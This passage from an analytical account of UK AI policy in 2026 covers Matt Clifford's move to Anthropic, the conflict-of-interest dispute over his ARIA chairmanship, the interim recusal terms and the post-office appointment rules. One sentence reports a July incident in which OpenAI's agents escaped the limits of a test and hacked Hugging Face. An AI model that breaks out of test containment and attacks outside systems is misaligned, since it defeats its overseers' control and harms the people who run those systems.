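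In June 2025, Baxter worried that the National Data Library, a project to make public data available for research and AI, might never get started. That proved too pessimistic. The project continued after Clifford left, and by January 2026 it had more than £100 million of funding, published guidelines on preparing government data for AI, and a first call for proposals, though the library was still far from finished.

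So the plan was less vulnerable to Clifford's departure than Luciana suggested. It depended more on the Prime Minister, and Burnham's arrival changed far more in a week than Clifford's exit had in a year. Priorities also seem to have shifted under Burnham. By 30 November 2026, his main message on AI was that humans must always keep control of it (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), whereas Starmer had launched the plan mainly as a programme for growth.

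Burnham kept the adviser post, and Leung stayed in it for his first ten weeks. She stepped down at the end of September because of personal circumstances, the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She also gave up her job as AISI's chief technology officer, but became its vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce.

Her departure left the post empty for a second time, but less now depended on one person because the government had a taskforce with its own chair and a senior official running it. On 22 October Number 10 was still looking for a replacement, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), which relayed a Guardian report. The new adviser would cover the most advanced AI and its use in public services, and help the government prepare for AI's effect on jobs, particularly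 those of new graduates.

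## The Anthropic job and the end of his ARIA chairmanship

On 2 September 2026, thirteen months after he left the adviser role for family reasons, Clifford announced that he was joining Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. He planned to stay on as chair of ARIA, the public research funder he had chaired since its foundation. Five days later he announced that he would give up the chair.

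### The job and the clash with ARIA

Clifford became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, in charge of its relations with governments outside North America. The Stack reported that he would answer to Tino Cuéllar, the new chief global affairs officer, in a policy team of 70. Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns* describes the post as full-time. Clifford wrote that no single actor should make the decisions that shape AI's impact, and that Anthropic took seriously people's wish for a say in how the technology is used. Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the job a "global lobbying role". Managing a company's relations with governments will sometimes involve trying to influence them.

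The UK was one of those governments. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) came out a month after Clifford became Starmer's adviser and aimed, among other things, to explore using Claude in public services. Nobody has shown that he was involved in it. Anthropic's interests in Britain had since grown. In August 2026 it signed a $45 billion computing deal with the British firm Nscale, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

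ARIA gives public money to researchers and companies, and much of the work it funds involves AI. The Next Web, citing Sifted, reported that the agency also held a commercial licence with Anthropic, as it did with other AI providers. Clifford would therefore have chaired an organisation that was paying his employer.

Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, was more worried about confidential information. As chair, Clifford could learn what British companies were working on and what they were worth, and Anthropic might want to buy some of them. It had already bought several start-ups, including the biotech firm Coefficient Bio for a reported $400 million. Darling gave no example of Clifford passing anything on, and The Next Web noted that nobody had accused him of impropriety. But even with good intentions, if he knew from ARIA that a start-up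 was running out of money, he could hardly forget it when a colleague at Anthropic asked whether the firm was worth an offer.

He would also have had reason to talk to ministers for both ARIA and Anthropic, so a minister who met him about ARIA's budget would have been meeting one of Anthropic's senior representatives. Darling added that British AI firms would now compete for public contracts against a man who had gained his government contacts as their champion. Clifford's resignation from ARIA could not resolve that complaint, which would apply even if he had never chaired the agency.

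### Why recusal satisfied officials

Officials learned of the planned job on 31 July, according to a letter from the science minister to Onwurah dated 18 September (McDonald, 2026). Officials at the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), which had taken over responsibility for ARIA from DSIT, assessed whether they could reduce the actual and perceived conflicts of interest enough for Clifford to remain as chair. In August they agreed mitigations with the interim Permanent Secretary. Clifford would recuse himself from decisions that might appear to benefit Anthropic, and further safeguards would prevent the company from gaining an advantage from what he learned at ARIA.

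Anthropic defended this arrangement by arguing that ARIA's executive, not its chair, decided on purchasing and on spending within programmes (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*). It also told Sifted that Clifford had no part in its commercial talks with ARIA and could not see them. The executive handled them with outside lawyers, behind an "ethical wall", a barrier that keeps information from people who have a conflict of interest. If this is right, Clifford had few chances to favour Anthropic directly, and could recuse himself when they arose.

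Clifford became chair on 15 August 2022 and wrote in September 2026 that he had completed his first full term the month before. Officials therefore heard about the Anthropic job roughly two weeks before that term ended. Unless ministers had already committed to a second term, BIST could easily have let him leave then and looked for someone else. McDonald's letter does not explain why it kept him.

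### Why it did not satisfy the committee chairs

On 4 September Onwurah wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, on behalf of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. About half of her letter concerned AI safety, including a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In the other half she called Clifford's plan to keep the ARIA chair a "clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment officials had made, and what would stop him from sharing commercially valuable information, "intentional or otherwise".

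Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, which scrutinises BIST, then sent six questions to the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, on 7 September. In the committee's letter, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), he asked what criteria the department had used and whether it had considered how the arrangement would look to Parliament and the public. He also complained that BIST had not told his committee directly that Clifford was resigning.

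Recusal could not give the two MPs everything they were asking for. It keeps a chair out of particular decisions, but he still reads the agency's papers, talks to its staff and meets ministers, and outsiders have to trust that he recuses himself when he should. The ethical wall also made it harder for Clifford to oversee the executive, as a chair is supposed to, because he could not check how ARIA's managers dealt with Anthropic if he was not allowed to see those dealings.

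Neither letter identifies a decision that the August terms would not have covered. That is hardly the MPs' fault, because BIST had not published the terms. But the officials' own test included perceived conflicts, and they seem to have misjudged those badly, since the arrangement lasted less than a week after the public learned of it.

### Was he forced out?

Clifford decided on 6 September to step down, McDonald wrote, and announced it the next day. He said he wanted "to ensure my new role at Anthropic doesn't become a distraction" from ARIA's work. According to The Next Web, the Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him to stand down. When Darling raised the matter on X, Clifford replied that no one had asked him to resign.

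His reply is consistent with the published record. In her letter, Onwurah asked for explanations, not his resignation, and Reynolds asked Clifford to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a replacement. A minister who had just forced someone out would be less likely to ask for two more months, but might still do so to avoid leaving the post empty.

But on 2 September Clifford meant to stay, and by 6 September he had changed his mind. The criticism is the only relevant change in those four days that is publicly known, and the word "distraction" is close to an admission that it mattered. He appears to have made the decision himself, under pressure, before anyone with the power to remove him had asked him to go.

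### The stricter interim terms

The handover's end date was 6 November, according to McDonald's letter and Clifford's statement, which Times Higher Education reported. Darling wrongly put the length of the handover at six months.

For those two months the interim Permanent Secretary agreed a tougher set of conditions:

| Subject | Condition until 6 November |
|---|---|
| Recusal | Clifford had to stay out of decisions that could influence the wider AI sector and give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, even indirectly |
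| Partnerships | ARIA could agree none with Anthropic |
| Information | Clifford could not use what he learned as chair to Anthropic's advantage, and ARIA had to avoid sharing sensitive information about the company or the AI sector inappropriately |
| Publicity | Clifford could not use the chair to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile |
| Anthropic's public positions | Clifford had to raise any that might conflict with his duties at ARIA |
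| Reporting | ARIA had to tell BIST every fortnight how it had used these measures |

The ban on partnerships was the strongest condition because it applied whether or not Clifford noticed a conflict and withdrew. ARIA could not make a deal with Anthropic, so nobody had to wonder whether he had influenced one. The ban also disadvantaged ARIA, which lost the option of working with a leading AI company. That was bearable for two months but would have been much harder to justify for another full term. The ban covered new agreements, and McDonald did not mention the existing licence.

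The fortnightly reports also improved on Clifford's terms as the Prime Minister's adviser, when DSIT published a recusal rule but no record of its use. But ARIA sent these reports to the department, and McDonald did not offer to publish them. The word "disproportionate" also left a familiar gap, because Clifford could still take part in a decision that helped Anthropic and its competitors equally.

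McDonald's letter shows that more than the end date had changed, though Clifford was still working for both organisations. The Next Web, writing before the letter, had argued that only the end date had changed.

McDonald's conditions dealt only with ARIA. Clifford had also been vice-chair of AISI's advisory board, and it is unclear whether he still sat on it when he joined Anthropic. If he did, he was advising a body that examined his employer's products. However, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026), published by Semafor on 9 September, reported that the company had declined to submit its latest model. Nothing published links Clifford to that decision. In December the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore told Parliament that AISI had a strong relationship with Anthropic and was still testing the most capable models before their release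 (Reed and Elmore, *USA*, 2026).

### The rules on jobs after public office

Clifford's public post at the time was the ARIA chairmanship, and he had left another public post in July 2025. The ten-week restriction on his work with EF had expired about eleven months before he joined Anthropic, and it would not have covered a job there anyway.

Former Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his Number 10 chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, had faced much longer restrictions when they went to Anthropic. Both left government in July 2024 and sought advice under the Business Appointment Rules, which are meant to stop former ministers and officials from misusing information, contacts or influence from their time in office. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments set the conditions below in its *Advice Letter* (2025) on Sunak and its *Advice Letter* (2025) on Booth-Smith.

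| | Sunak | Booth-Smith | Clifford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between leaving Number 10 and the Anthropic job | About 14 months | More than 11 months | 13 months |
| Work at Anthropic | Part-time internal advice on strategy | Full-time external affairs, including new contacts in Europe | Full-time relations with governments outside North America |
| Dealings with the UK government for Anthropic | No lobbying and no starting contact, for two years after leaving office | No lobbying and no engagement, for two years after leaving office | No published ban |
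| Contacts made in government | No use of them to influence policy or win business, for two years | The same, plus no lobbying of contacts in other governments to win business | No published ban |

Clifford had waited about as long as the other two, but their conditions ran for two years from the day they left office. On the same terms, he could not have lobbied the UK government for Anthropic until the end of July 2027, almost eleven months into the job. Booth-Smith's last condition would also have been awkward, because Clifford's job was to deal with foreign governments and he had got to know many of them while preparing the Bletchley summit for Sunak.

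These rules probably did not apply to him. According to the letter on Booth-Smith, they bind Crown servants through the codes for civil servants, special advisers, diplomats and the armed forces, and a separate version covers former ministers. Clifford was an unpaid outsider appointed directly by ministers, and he seems to have belonged to none of these groups. No official ruling on his position appears to be public. McDonald's account of the August assessment mentions only the code for board members of public bodies, which applied to Clifford as chair of ARIA.

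There is a case for lighter rules. Busy people in industry may be less willing to give the government free advice if they have to give up related work for two years afterwards. In Sunak's case, the committee also thought that a change of government had made what he knew less valuable, and Burnham's arrival in July 2026 similarly made what Clifford knew of Starmer's plans less valuable.

But an adviser's influence does not depend on a salary. Clifford reported to the Prime Minister and had written the AI strategy, so he was closer to AI policy than Booth-Smith. The committee restricted Booth-Smith even though he had met Anthropic only once, as a silent observer. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy told the Guardian that people who take detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company soon after leaving government can make it harder for the state to argue for caution later. That concern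 applies to Clifford as much as to a former minister.

### The replies and the search for a successor

Byrne had asked for an answer by 11 September. No reply to him appears to be public, although McDonald's letter to Onwurah covers some of the same points. It gives the date officials heard about the job and outlines the August terms. It does not include the assessment, which Byrne had asked the government to publish, or the criteria officials used to judge that Clifford could stay.

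McDonald defended the mitigations but asked his officials to review how BIST, as a new department, manages conflicts of interest. He set no deadline and did not promise to publish the result. The review was narrower than Byrne had in mind, since the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee had asked whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior public policy roles and large technology companies.

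BIST was meant to begin the search for a new chair of ARIA during the handover. It does not appear to have named one by early December, a month after Clifford was due to leave.
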